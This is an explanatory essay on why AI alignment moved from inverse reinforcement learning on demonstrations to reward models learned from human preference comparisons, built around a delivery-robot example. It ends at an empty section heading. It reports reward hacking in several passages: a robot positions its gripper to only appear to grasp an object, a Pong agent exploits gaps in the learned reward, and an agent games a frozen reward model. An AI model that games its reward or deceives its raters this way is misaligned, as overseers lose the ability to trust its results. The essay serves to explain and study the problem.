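# Why preference comparisons displaced inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations in AI alignment

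## How does a machine learn a goal from demonstrations, and how from comparisons?

Engineers often cannot write down what they want a machine to do, so they need methods for inferring the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that infer a goal from the behaviour of a person or another expert. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses comparisons. People pick the better of two samples of a machine's behaviour, and a neural network learns to predict their choices.

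Around 2016 IRL was a leading proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, still presented it as one way to align machines with human values, but argued that it cannot work without further assumptions. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, had already trained agents on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The developers of large language models later adopted that method instead of IRL.

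### A robot with three routes

A delivery robot can carry parcels from a depot to a customer by three routes. The canal path takes 12 minutes and crosses no roads, the high street takes 10 minutes and crosses two, and the back lane takes 8 minutes and crosses four. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick a street at each junction. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that turns the robot's observations into a probability for each possible action. A *trajectory* is one run of behaviour, here a whole trip from depot to door, including every position and turn.

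A *reward function* scores behaviour. Suppose the company deducts half a point for each minute and one point for each road crossing, so the canal path totals −6, the high street −7 and the back lane −8. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to earn a high total. The robot makes trips, adds up the reward for each, and shifts its policy towards the choices that scored well, until it nearly always takes the canal path.

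The numbers in a reward function are hard to choose. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) illustrates this with motorway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane position and much else, and Abbeel and Ng admitted that, though they could drive competently, they could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. They reported that engineers adjusted reward functions by hand until the behaviour looked right. People teach teenagers to drive by showing them how, rather than by giving them a formula.

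### Copying the behaviour or inferring the reward

Suppose an experienced courier steers the robot by remote control for 100 recorded trips. Each trip is a *demonstration*. The company can use the recordings in two different ways, which *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes as the two major frameworks of imitation learning.

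One method is *behavioural cloning*, in which the company trains a policy to predict the courier's next action from the current situation, much as it would train a classifier to label photographs. This method uses no reward function. For a language model, whose trajectory is a prompt and its answer, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning, and the model learns to predict the answers that people wrote.

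The other method is IRL, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. The company looks for the reward function the courier seems to be pursuing, then trains the robot on it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The two robots may behave identically on the streets where the courier worked, but they behave differently when the company opens a depot in another town. The cloned policy has learned which way the courier turned at particular junctions, so it has little to guide it at a junction unlike any of those. The other robot has inferred a penalty per minute and a penalty per crossing, which apply to any street map. Abbeel and Ng argued for IRL on these grounds, calling the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The cloned policy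 is also trained to copy the courier, including any mistakes. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, observe that a policy trained on an inferred reward can do better than the demonstrations if the method allows for mistakes by the demonstrator.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

These advantages depend on finding the right reward, and the founding paper of the field already identified the obstacle. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as the extraction of a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They began by characterising every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. The condition is simple in words: in every state, the action that the demonstrator takes must lead to at least as much future reward as any alternative. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse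 Reinforcement Learning*, derives it from Bellman's principle, by which a policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in any single state would improve it. For a demonstrator who always takes action 1, the condition reads

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

R lists the reward of each state. P₁ and Pₐ hold the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the two actions, I is the identity matrix, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the future reward the demonstrator can expect from each state.

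If every entry of R is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds whatever the demonstrator did. No behaviour then earns more reward than any other, so all behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell identified this degeneracy, the existence of a large set of rewards that all make the observed policy optimal, as a key issue in every version of the problem they studied.

Other rewards besides the zero reward also fit the demonstrations. Suppose the courier takes the canal path every time. That path is best whenever the penalty for a crossing is at least as large as the penalty for a minute. The company's own reward meets this condition, but so does one that deducts half a point per crossing and ignores time, and so does one that gives the robot a point for every minute it spends outdoors. The courier's choices among the three routes can't distinguish these rewards. Then the council closes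 the canal path and signposts a detour that takes an hour and crosses no roads. The company's reward gives the detour −30 and the high street −7, so the robot takes the high street. The reward that ignores time gives the detour 0 and the high street −1, so the robot takes the hour-long detour.

Ng and Russell's remedy was a heuristic for choosing among the rewards that fit: pick one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. Linear programming could then solve the problem efficiently. On the robot's map, though, the canal path beats the high street by twice the difference between the two penalties. If both penalties must lie between zero and one, the separation is widest when the penalty is one for crossings and zero for minutes. The heuristic therefore produces a reward that ignores time, though nothing in the courier's behaviour supports that reward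 over the others that fit.

Abbeel and Ng showed how to nearly match the courier's performance without resolving the ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes and crossings, with unknown weights. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the courier outscores it by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy on those weights, finds the weights under which the courier outscores both policies by the widest margin, and repeats until that margin is negligible. By then some mixture of the policies has nearly the same average minutes and crossings as the courier. Since the score depends only on those averages, the mixture does about as well as the courier under any weights, including the true ones. The number of demonstrations sufficient for this guarantee grows with the number of features and does not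 depend on the number of states.

The algorithm may never recover the courier's reward, as its authors acknowledged. That doesn't matter to someone who wants a robot to perform as the courier did in the same town, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn what people value and act on it in new circumstances. Tucker and colleagues note that a policy obtained this way can do arbitrarily badly once the environment's dynamics change, even if the reward stays the same.

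### Maximum-entropy IRL and the normalising sum

Real couriers also vary. Say that of the 100 trips, 50 follow the canal, 30 the high street and 20 the back lane. The only rewards under which every one of those trips is optimal score all three routes equally, which explains nothing about why the canal is the favourite. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the demand for optimality and replaced it with a probability:

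P(trajectory) = exp(R) / Z

Here R is the total reward of the trajectory. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each additional point of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by about 2.7. The formula follows from the principle that gives the method its name. Among all probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's average features, the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond that match.

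Z, the *normalising sum* or partition function, is the total of exp(R) over every possible trajectory. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. With the company's reward and only three routes, anyone can calculate Z by hand.

| Route | Minutes | Crossings | Total reward R | exp(R) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 12 | 0 | −6 | 0.00248 | 67% |
| High street | 10 | 2 | −7 | 0.00091 | 24% |
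| Back lane | 8 | 4 | −8 | 0.00034 | 9% |
| Sum (Z) | | | | 0.00373 | 100% |

The method fits the reward to the demonstrations by adjusting the penalties until the courier's trips are as probable as possible. The difference between the courier's average and the predicted average sets the direction of each adjustment. The courier crossed 1.4 roads per trip, but the probabilities in the table predict an average of 0.85, so the table's penalty for crossings is too large. The method reduces the penalty, recomputes the probabilities and compares again, stopping when the averages agree. That happens when the penalty for a crossing is about 0.23 points larger than the penalty for a minute. The predicted shares are then 49, 31 and 19 per cent, close to what the courier did.

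Ziebart and colleagues used a very similar map to illustrate a consequence of normalising over whole trips. Suppose all three routes are equally good, but the canal path and the high street leave the depot by the same gate and the back lane leaves by another. A model that assigns probabilities turn by turn, according to the best route behind each gate, sends half the trips down the back lane and a quarter down each of the others. The maximum-entropy formula gives each route a third, as it should when their rewards are equal.

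Economists had reached the same model separately. In their version, called dynamic discrete choice, each option's value to a person includes a random shock that observers cannot see (the courier spots a friend on the high street, say), and the person takes the option with the highest total. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that this account and entropy-based IRL produce identical behaviour under the standard distribution of shocks, so observing behaviour cannot show which is correct. The formula therefore assumes that departures from the best route are noise of one particular kind, and it does not allow for a courier who is systematically mistaken.

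The probability model does not remove the ambiguity either. The courier's 100 trips fix only the gap between the two penalties, at 0.23. A penalty of 0.23 per crossing with time ignored predicts the same shares as a penalty of 1.23 per crossing and 1 per minute, because on this map every minute saved requires exactly one extra crossing. Observing the courier on a different map would help, but recording more trips on this one would not. Following Amin and Singh, Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this ambiguity, which comes from watching the demonstrator in too few environments, from ambiguity that no environment can remove, such as the freedom to add a constant to a reward or multiply it by a positive number. They add a further source of ambiguity, which is uncertainty about how rationally the demonstrator plans.

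Later theorems establish exactly how much demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that even with complete knowledge of a policy that gives every action some chance, one can assign any long-run value to each state and find a reward function that yields both those values and that policy. These reward functions differ only by what is known as potential shaping. Suppose each place in town has a number, which is added to the robot's reward when it arrives and subtracted when it leaves. These changes add up to the same total on every route from the depot to the same door, so they don't affect the choice of route. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state spaces. It shows that, with the starting conditions and dynamics fixed, demonstrations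 determine the reward except for potential shaping and whatever the optimal policy has no chance of encountering, such as the hour-long detour.

Z is also hard to compute, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues could not have listed every route through the road network around Pittsburgh, which has more than 300,000 segments, so they computed the sum backwards from the destination. Each junction has a partial Z, calculated by multiplying exp of the reward for each exit street by the partial Z of the junction at the street's far end, then adding the results. The probability of taking an exit is its share of the junction's total. A second pass, forwards from the start, gives the expected use of each street.

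They trained the model on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers and tested it on 7,403 trips held out from training. The route it rated most likely shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72 per cent for a model that always predicted the fastest route and 77 per cent for the turn-by-turn IRL model. The differences were statistically significant, though the gain over the turn-by-turn model was small.

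The backward calculation requires a finite set of states and known consequences for every action, and a robot that sees the world through a camera has neither. According to Tucker and colleagues, much of the IRL research that followed removed these requirements one at a time.

### Learning from comparisons

Now let a dispatcher take the courier's place. She steers nothing. The company shows her recordings of two trips that the robot made by itself, one along the canal and one along the back lane, and she picks the one she prefers. Her answer is a *preference comparison*, a judgement of which of two trajectories is better. To turn such answers into a reward, RLHF relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that statisticians use for pairwise contests of all sorts, sports fixtures among them:

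P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The odds in favour of A are therefore the exponential of the difference between the two rewards. Under the company's reward, the dispatcher would prefer the canal path to the high street 73 per cent of the time and to the back lane 88 per cent of the time. The formula also works in reverse, recovering rewards from answers. If she chooses the canal over the high street 60 times out of 100, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the canal's reward is higher by the logarithm of 1.5, about 0.4 points.

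In practice, a neural network called the *reward model* gives each trajectory a score, and training adjusts the network until the Bradley–Terry probabilities fit the answers as well as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model. According to Zhang and colleagues, learning from comparisons differs from IRL only in the evidence it uses, since both aim to learn a person's hidden reward function.

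The Bradley–Terry formula closely resembles the maximum-entropy one, so some researchers count preference training as a form of IRL. But the maximum-entropy denominator, Z, sums over every possible trajectory, while the Bradley–Terry denominator has only two terms, one for each trip the dispatcher is comparing, so computing it doesn't require a map of the town.

Comparisons leave some ambiguity too. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every trip's reward changes nothing, and questions about the three original routes would again reveal only the gap between the two penalties. Even if a dispatcher could report the exact total for every possible trip, the reward of each separate step would remain undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two reward functions give identical totals on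 all possible trips exactly when they differ only by a form of potential shaping and by the rewards of steps that can never occur. This remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless because it does not change the ranking of any two trips.

Comparisons let the company choose what to ask, which the courier's recordings could not. It can ask the dispatcher to compare the high street with the hour-long detour, which no courier would have demonstrated, and her answer helps distinguish between the candidate rewards. Under the company's reward, she is almost certain to pick the high street, while under the reward that ignores time, she has a 73 per cent chance of picking the detour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists such active queries among the advantages of feedback over demonstrations.

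### What comparisons replaced

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, working independently. The advance in 2017 was making the method work with deep neural networks.

Researchers also continued to study IRL. Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote a tutorial, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, on what they called its most popular formulation, a refinement of the 2008 method, and theorists were still proving new results about it in 2026. Alignment practitioners gave up only the step of inferring a reward function from demonstrations.

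Demonstrations stayed in use as training data. Zhang and colleagues report that Ibarz and colleagues, who extended the 2017 method in 2018, first trained their agents on human demonstrations and then refined them with preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise describe feedback as a way to shape abilities that a system has already acquired by behavioural cloning. A delivery company using this approach would clone the courier's 100 trips to give the robot a starting policy that can get it across town. The dispatcher would then compare the robot's own trips, and the company would fit a reward model to her answers and train the robot against it, so that her judgements define the goal.

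The two methods can overlap. Ibarz and colleagues also added the demonstrations to the preference data, assuming that a human's trajectory is always better than the agent's. Each such pair gives the reward model some information about the demonstrator's goal, so the model is, to a limited extent, inferring a reward from demonstrations.

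## What did the 2017 experiments show, and how did research agendas change?

In 2016 two groups of researchers described the problem of teaching machines human goals, each from a different starting point. Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan started from IRL, which Russell and Abbeel had helped found, and proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a game between a person and a machine.

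Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) summarise the rules of the game in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Both players, a person and a machine, begin with the same beliefs about which reward functions the person might have. Only the person then learns which one is hers, and both act to earn as much of her reward as they can. Plain IRL assumes that a demonstrator pursues her goal while the machine watches. In the game she also has a reason to inform the machine, because a machine that knows her goal can help her more. The courier might steer the robot the long way round a busy junction, even though this takes longer, just to show it how much crossings matter.

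In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Christiano and four co-authors described ways reinforcement learning can go wrong, including harmful side effects and *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits loopholes in its reward function to get more reward than its designers intended. They also posed a problem they called scalable oversight: how to train an agent when people can give feedback on only a little of what it does. Because that feedback consists of judgements of the agent's own behaviour, the obvious remedy is to learn more from each judgement. Amodei and Christiano returned to the problem in 2017 with a method based on work from five years earlier.

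### Learning from rankings in 2012

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wrote *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind. An engineer may want a certain pattern from a swarm without knowing what to reward each robot for, and she can't steer the robots through it herself. But she can watch two attempts and say which is better.

Their algorithm learns a policy from those judgements in a loop. The robot shows the expert one run, and she says whether it improves on the best run so far. The algorithm automatically builds a set of situations from the robot's sensor and motor readings, and describes each run by the share of time the robot spent in each situation. It looks for weights on those shares that reproduce her rankings. Then it searches for a new policy to show her, favouring one that does well against the current best run when averaged over all the weights that fit her answers.

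Akrour and colleagues compared this method with IRL, using Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, on two small simulated problems: choosing drug doses for a cancer patient and driving an underpowered car up a hill. A program stood in for the expert and ranked the runs by a fixed rule. The IRL algorithm, which had an expert trajectory from the start, found the optimal policy in its second round on the cancer problem and after an average of seven rounds on the hill problem. The ranking method found it after 15 rounds on both. IRL therefore took fewer rounds when it had a good demonstration, but the ranking method needed only 15 yes-or-no answers and no demonstration. Neither problem resembled the swarm, where IRL can't be used because no demonstration exists.

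In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli gave a similar reason in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*: an expert may recognise the right behaviour in a complex robot without being able to produce it. Akrour's group asked experts to rank whole runs, whereas Wilson and colleagues showed them pairs of short clips that began from the same situation, reasoning that short clips are easier to assess.

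Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the policies that the expert might have in mind and updates it after each answer. It can choose its questions in two ways. One strategy draws two likely policies and asks about a situation in which they behave differently. The other, which is slower, picks the question whose answer should change the distribution most. Again a program played the expert, this time on four benchmark problems, including the same hill and a bicycle that the agent had to keep upright. The algorithm learned the target policy on all four. On the hill, it needed more than 500 random questions to do as well as it did with 50 chosen by the slower strategy, but on the bicycle and on a two-link acrobatic robot the choice of questions made little difference.

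### How the 2017 method worked

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that their algorithm follows Akrour's basic approach and that their way of questioning people closely follows Wilson's. They claimed scale as their contribution. Akrour's group had assumed a linear reward and worked on small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom in the continuous ones. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and agents that play Atari games from the screen image alone. They replaced the linear reward with a neural network. They also questioned real people, which Wilson's group had not done.

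The method maintains two networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes update them in parallel. In the first, the policy acts in its environment and trains on the reward model's scores. The second picks pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person to compare. The third fits the reward model to the person's answers and passes the updated version back to the policy. Because no process waits for the others, the reward function keeps changing while the policy trains on it. The experiments therefore used policy-gradient algorithms, which cope fairly well with a changing reward function.

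Each clip lasted between one and two seconds. The person could prefer either clip, call a tie, or say that she couldn't tell, in which case the system discarded the pair. Unlike Wilson's pairs, the two clips usually began in different situations, because the method did not require resetting the environment to any chosen state. One Atari clip might show an agent with three lives left and the other an agent with one. Raters were told to ignore how the agent had got there and to choose the clip in which better things happened.

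The reward model scores every step, and a clip's reward is the sum over its steps. With the two sums in the Bradley–Terry formula, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred)]

The sum runs over all the answers. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is one and μ₂ is zero, and if she chose clip 2, the values swap. For a tie, both are one half. The loss is small when the reward model gives high probability to the answers people gave.

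Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward between two clips grows, but a real rater sometimes presses the wrong key even when the difference is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which makes the predicted probability 0.9 times the Bradley–Terry value plus 0.05. If the reward model scores one clip ten points above the other and the rater picks the lower-scoring one, the plain formula adds 10 to the loss for that answer, and the adjusted formula adds about 3. A single slip therefore has much less effect on the learned reward.

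They also trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the answers. The system put the models' scores on a common scale and gave the policy the average. The system also used the models to choose questions. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it would send, used each model to predict which clip a person would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The authors called this a crude substitute for estimating how useful each answer would be, which is closer to what Akrour's group had done.

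Requests for comparisons were frequent at first and became rarer as training went on. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed the behaviour of an untrained policy. On Atari, the reward model was trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that recent answers would still influence it after the agent's behaviour had changed.

The authors also took two precautions to keep the agent from learning the goal without the comparisons. Standard versions of the robotics tasks end the episode when the robot falls over, so a learning algorithm can infer from the ending alone that falling matters. The authors replaced these endings with penalties that the agent had to learn about from comparisons. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens.

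### What the agents learned

The experiments covered 15 standard benchmark tasks, whose true reward the authors could hide from the agent, and three behaviours that had no reward function.

| Task | Who judged | Comparisons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | Contractors on six, an author on two | 700 per task | Close to reinforcement learning on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, better than the true score on one and a failure on another |
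| Backflips by Hopper, a one-legged robot | The authors | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, running on one leg | The authors | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | The authors | About 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the time, confused by changes of background |

The benchmark experiments compared agents trained on human preferences with two other groups. One group learned by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The other used the same method as the human-trained agents, but with synthetic answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The synthetic runs show what the method could achieve with perfectly consistent raters, and the gap between them and the human runs shows the effect of human error.

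On the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers clearly did better. This was apparently because the instructions asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but a less useful one. With 1,400 synthetic answers, the method did slightly better than reinforcement learning on the true reward. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that the learned reward may give credit to whatever usually comes before success, so the policy gets useful signals earlier.

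The authors told contractors to judge Hopper first by its movement to the right and to use height only to break ties. The experiment therefore tests whether thousands of small choices can teach an agent a goal that someone has already stated, not whether comparisons can uncover wishes nobody has put into words. The backflip comes closer to testing the latter, since the authors judged it by eye and doubted that anyone could easily write a reward for it.

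The Atari games were harder. With synthetic answers, the method matched or nearly matched reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, approached its performance more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and fell short on Space Invaders and Breakout, although the agents improved a great deal on both. On most games, human answers did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic ones. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that this gap may have come from rating errors, inconsistency between contractors, and their uneven pace of work, which bunched the answers around a few stages of training.

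Two games did not fit that pattern. In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, and the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The paper suggests that one- or two-second clips of the game can confuse viewers. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the one trained on the true score. An agent that explores at random almost never overtakes a car, so the true score gives it almost nothing to learn from, whereas the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

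Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, while the curves for synthetic feedback and the true reward average five runs on the robotics tasks and three on Atari. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run, and the paper notes that training on learned rewards was more variable still. Differences on any one task, including Ant and Enduro, could therefore partly reflect luck.

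The main claim was that the method needed little human feedback, which directly answers the scalable oversight problem. Christiano and colleagues put the share of the agent's interactions on which people gave feedback at less than 1 per cent in the preprint and about 0.1 per cent in the conference abstract. The Atari settings imply about half a per cent, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps and a training run has 50 million.

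A policy can also learn to exploit raters' mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators had one camera angle, so their comparisons rewarded behavior that looked right from that angle. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

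### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues removed or changed the method's components one at a time to find out which ones it needed. These tests used 700 synthetic answers on the robotics tasks and 5,500 on Atari.

The most instructive change was to have the system ask all its questions at the start of training and then stop updating the reward model. An untrained policy encounters only a small part of what can happen, so a reward model trained only on its clips learns only part of the goal. On Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it settled into extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model scored these rallies well because nothing bad happened in them. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concluded that human feedback has to continue while the agent learns. Similarly,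 a dispatcher training a delivery robot would have to keep judging its trips after the first week, because the trained robot will do things that none of those early trips contained.

The choice of questions mattered less than one might expect. On some tasks, asking about the clips on which the three reward models disagreed produced worse agents than asking about random clips. This fits Wilson's mixed results, and it weakens one theoretical advantage of comparisons, that the learner can choose what to ask. The learner could do so in 2017, but the method for choosing questions was unreliable.

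Another test trained the reward model to predict each clip's exact total under the true reward, instead of which of two clips was better. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so widely that exact totals are hard to predict, and a comparison needs only the order. On Atari, where the researchers had clipped rewards to a narrow range, the two versions performed differently from game to game and neither was consistently better. The researchers' main reason for using comparisons was that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. The test used synthetic answers, so it couldn't check this claim, which rests on the researchers' experience.

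Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. When the researchers shortened the clips to a single frame on the robotics tasks, performance dropped sharply, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. People needed a moment to understand any clip, however short, and beyond a certain length their judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that proportional range. Short clips also let them collect roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time.

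### Why the authors did not use IRL

In their introduction, Christiano and colleagues briefly objected that IRL and behavioural cloning do not apply directly to behaviour that people find hard to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many degrees of freedom and a non-human body. People cannot easily steer Hopper, a single leg with a few joints, through a backflip, but they can see whether it has done one. Akrour and Wilson had both made the same objection in 2012.

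The experiments illustrate the argument but do not test it, because the only baselines are the synthetic answers and reinforcement learning on the true reward. The appendix contains no run with IRL or any other method that learns from demonstrations. The paper therefore shows that comparisons can replace a reward function that the agent cannot see, but not that they work better than demonstrations on these or any other tasks. In the one head-to-head test in this line of work, Akrour's, IRL had been faster.

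The stated reason for leaving IRL aside, that some behaviors are hard for people to demonstrate, fits robot tasks like the backflip much better than it fits the Atari games. The seven games took up most of the raters' time, but people play them for fun, and the contractors had to play for five minutes before judging any clips. A researcher could have recorded those sessions and run IRL on them.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" placed its work in the same trend as a 2016 paper that scaled IRL up to neural networks, and did not describe IRL as a failure. Its method could, according to the paper, be seen as a specific instance of CIRL in which the person may take part only by stating preferences. On this account, comparisons fit within the 2016 framework as one more way for the person in the game to tell the machine what she wants.

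### Reward modelling becomes an agenda

By the end of 2018 the emphasis had changed. Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, asked how to create agents that behave as a user intends, which they called the agent alignment problem. They proposed *reward modelling*, which extends the 2017 method to any form of feedback a user can give. They called it the most promising direction then available, but warned that it was not guaranteed to succeed.

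The agenda assumes that, given enough data, machines can learn users' intentions with sufficient accuracy, much as they learn to tell cats from dogs without a formal definition of either. It also assumes that for many tasks people find it easier to evaluate outcomes than to produce the right behaviour. If the second assumption holds, users can train agents to do things that the users can't do themselves.

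For tasks that people can't evaluate unaided, Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents trained by the same method help with the evaluation. Suppose someone wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading and grading whole novels would take too long, so she first trains other agents on narrower jobs, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar and tracking how the characters develop. She can judge those results herself because each job is simpler than writing a novel, and she then uses these agents to help her judge the novel-writing agent. Each generation of agents would help people evaluate a more capable one, but Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would grow or shrink from one generation to the next.

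In this scheme IRL became a special case of reward modelling in which the feedback consists of demonstrated trajectories. Demonstrations still counted as useful feedback, alongside preferences. Leike and colleagues objected to IRL as it stood because demonstrations are ambiguous, for which they cited Ng and Russell and Armstrong and Mindermann, and because IRL assumes that a person acts directly on her goal even when that is an inefficient way to communicate it. For example, it is much easier to say that one would like coffee at eight every morning than to make coffee at eight several days in a row while a robot watches.

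CIRL was an attempt to fix that second fault, and Leike and colleagues credited it with the insight that finding efficient ways to communicate intentions is a key part of alignment. But they did not think that anyone could solve the game in practice. CIRL needs a good starting distribution over possible reward functions, so it replaces the problem of specifying a reward with that of specifying the distribution. It also assumes that the person can observe her own reward function, in which case she could write it down and give it to a reinforcement learning algorithm instead.

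Leike and colleagues pointed out several advantages of a separate reward model that also apply to a reward function inferred by IRL. The user need not comment on every action, researchers can check the goal separately from the behaviour, and they can switch to a better reinforcement learning algorithm when one arrives. Judgements do have an advantage over demonstrations in *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a good or bad result. A demonstrator has to solve this problem because she must know which action to take at each step. A dispatcher who sees that a parcel arrived late does not need to know which turn caused the delay, because the system will learn this by trial and error through reinforcement learning. Leike and colleagues expected that methods which leave credit assignment to the user would rarely produce behaviour far beyond human ability.

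Leike and colleagues suggested that an agent's ability to game its reward model might be the greatest weakness of the approach. They presented an experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it. Over time, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score fell sharply. This is a more severe form of the Pong problem, because the reward model had learned throughout an earlier agent's training and the new agent still found a way to exploit it. Across nine Atari games, the learned reward tracked the true score well in some, such as BeamRider and Hero, and badly in others, such as Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. Leike and colleagues discussed remedies including continued feedback during training and training other agents to look for loopholes.

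IRL kept one unexpected role in the agenda. Researchers had hoped it would reveal what people want, but now it served, at least in theory, to describe the goals a trained agent seems to pursue. Even a perfect reward model can produce a badly behaved policy if training stalls or the agent explores too little. Leike and colleagues defined the size of this failure as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect IRL would recover from the agent's behaviour.

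### How much was down to people?

The author lists overlap heavily. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote both *Concrete Problems* and the 2017 paper. Leike, Martic and Legg co-wrote the 2017 paper and, with three others, the 2018 agenda, on which Christiano and Amodei gave detailed feedback. Krakovna, Evans, Orseau and Ortega are acknowledged in both the 2017 paper and the agenda. None of CIRL's four authors co-wrote the 2017 paper or the agenda.

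The laboratories encouraged the connection. Christiano and colleagues thanked OpenAI and DeepMind for supporting the collaboration, and OpenAI's post announced that the two organisations planned to continue working together. At DeepMind, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) introduced the work in *Learning through human feedback* by explaining why the company had a team dedicated to technical AI safety. A small group backed by both laboratories took the idea from a problem statement in 2016 to an experiment in 2017 and a research programme in 2018, which largely explains why the approach became established there so quickly.

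The collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind explains the choice of comparisons less well. The researchers gave technical reasons: some behaviour is hard to demonstrate, and demonstrating is a slow way to communicate. These statements are weak evidence on their own, because researchers seldom report personal influences on their choice of method. Stronger evidence is that Akrour's group at Université Paris-Sud and Wilson's at Oregon State University had both published the central reason in 2012, before the collaboration, so it did not depend on what anyone at OpenAI or DeepMind favoured.

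The two university groups also had much of the method, but the leading safety proposal of 2016 still built on IRL. Neither group had demonstrated the method at the scale of modern deep reinforcement learning. The laboratories' wealth doesn't fully explain that gap, since an Atari run took about a day on a machine with a single graphics processor. Experience with deep reinforcement learning probably mattered more, as did Amodei and Christiano's existing interest in the oversight problem. But the people who spread the method had also just made it work, so their papers are not enough to separate the influence of the group from the influence of the result.

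## Are comparisons cheaper than demonstrations?

Researchers often say they prefer comparisons because demonstrations are expensive. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023), for example, counts expert demonstrations among the "more expensive forms of human feedback", but adds that learning a reward from comparisons usually takes thousands of answers. "Expensive" can mean that each item takes a person a long time, that the work requires skill, or that the machine learns little from an hour of it. In the early experiments, each comparison took less time and skill than a demonstration, but the machine often learned more from an hour of demonstrations.

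### Time and skill

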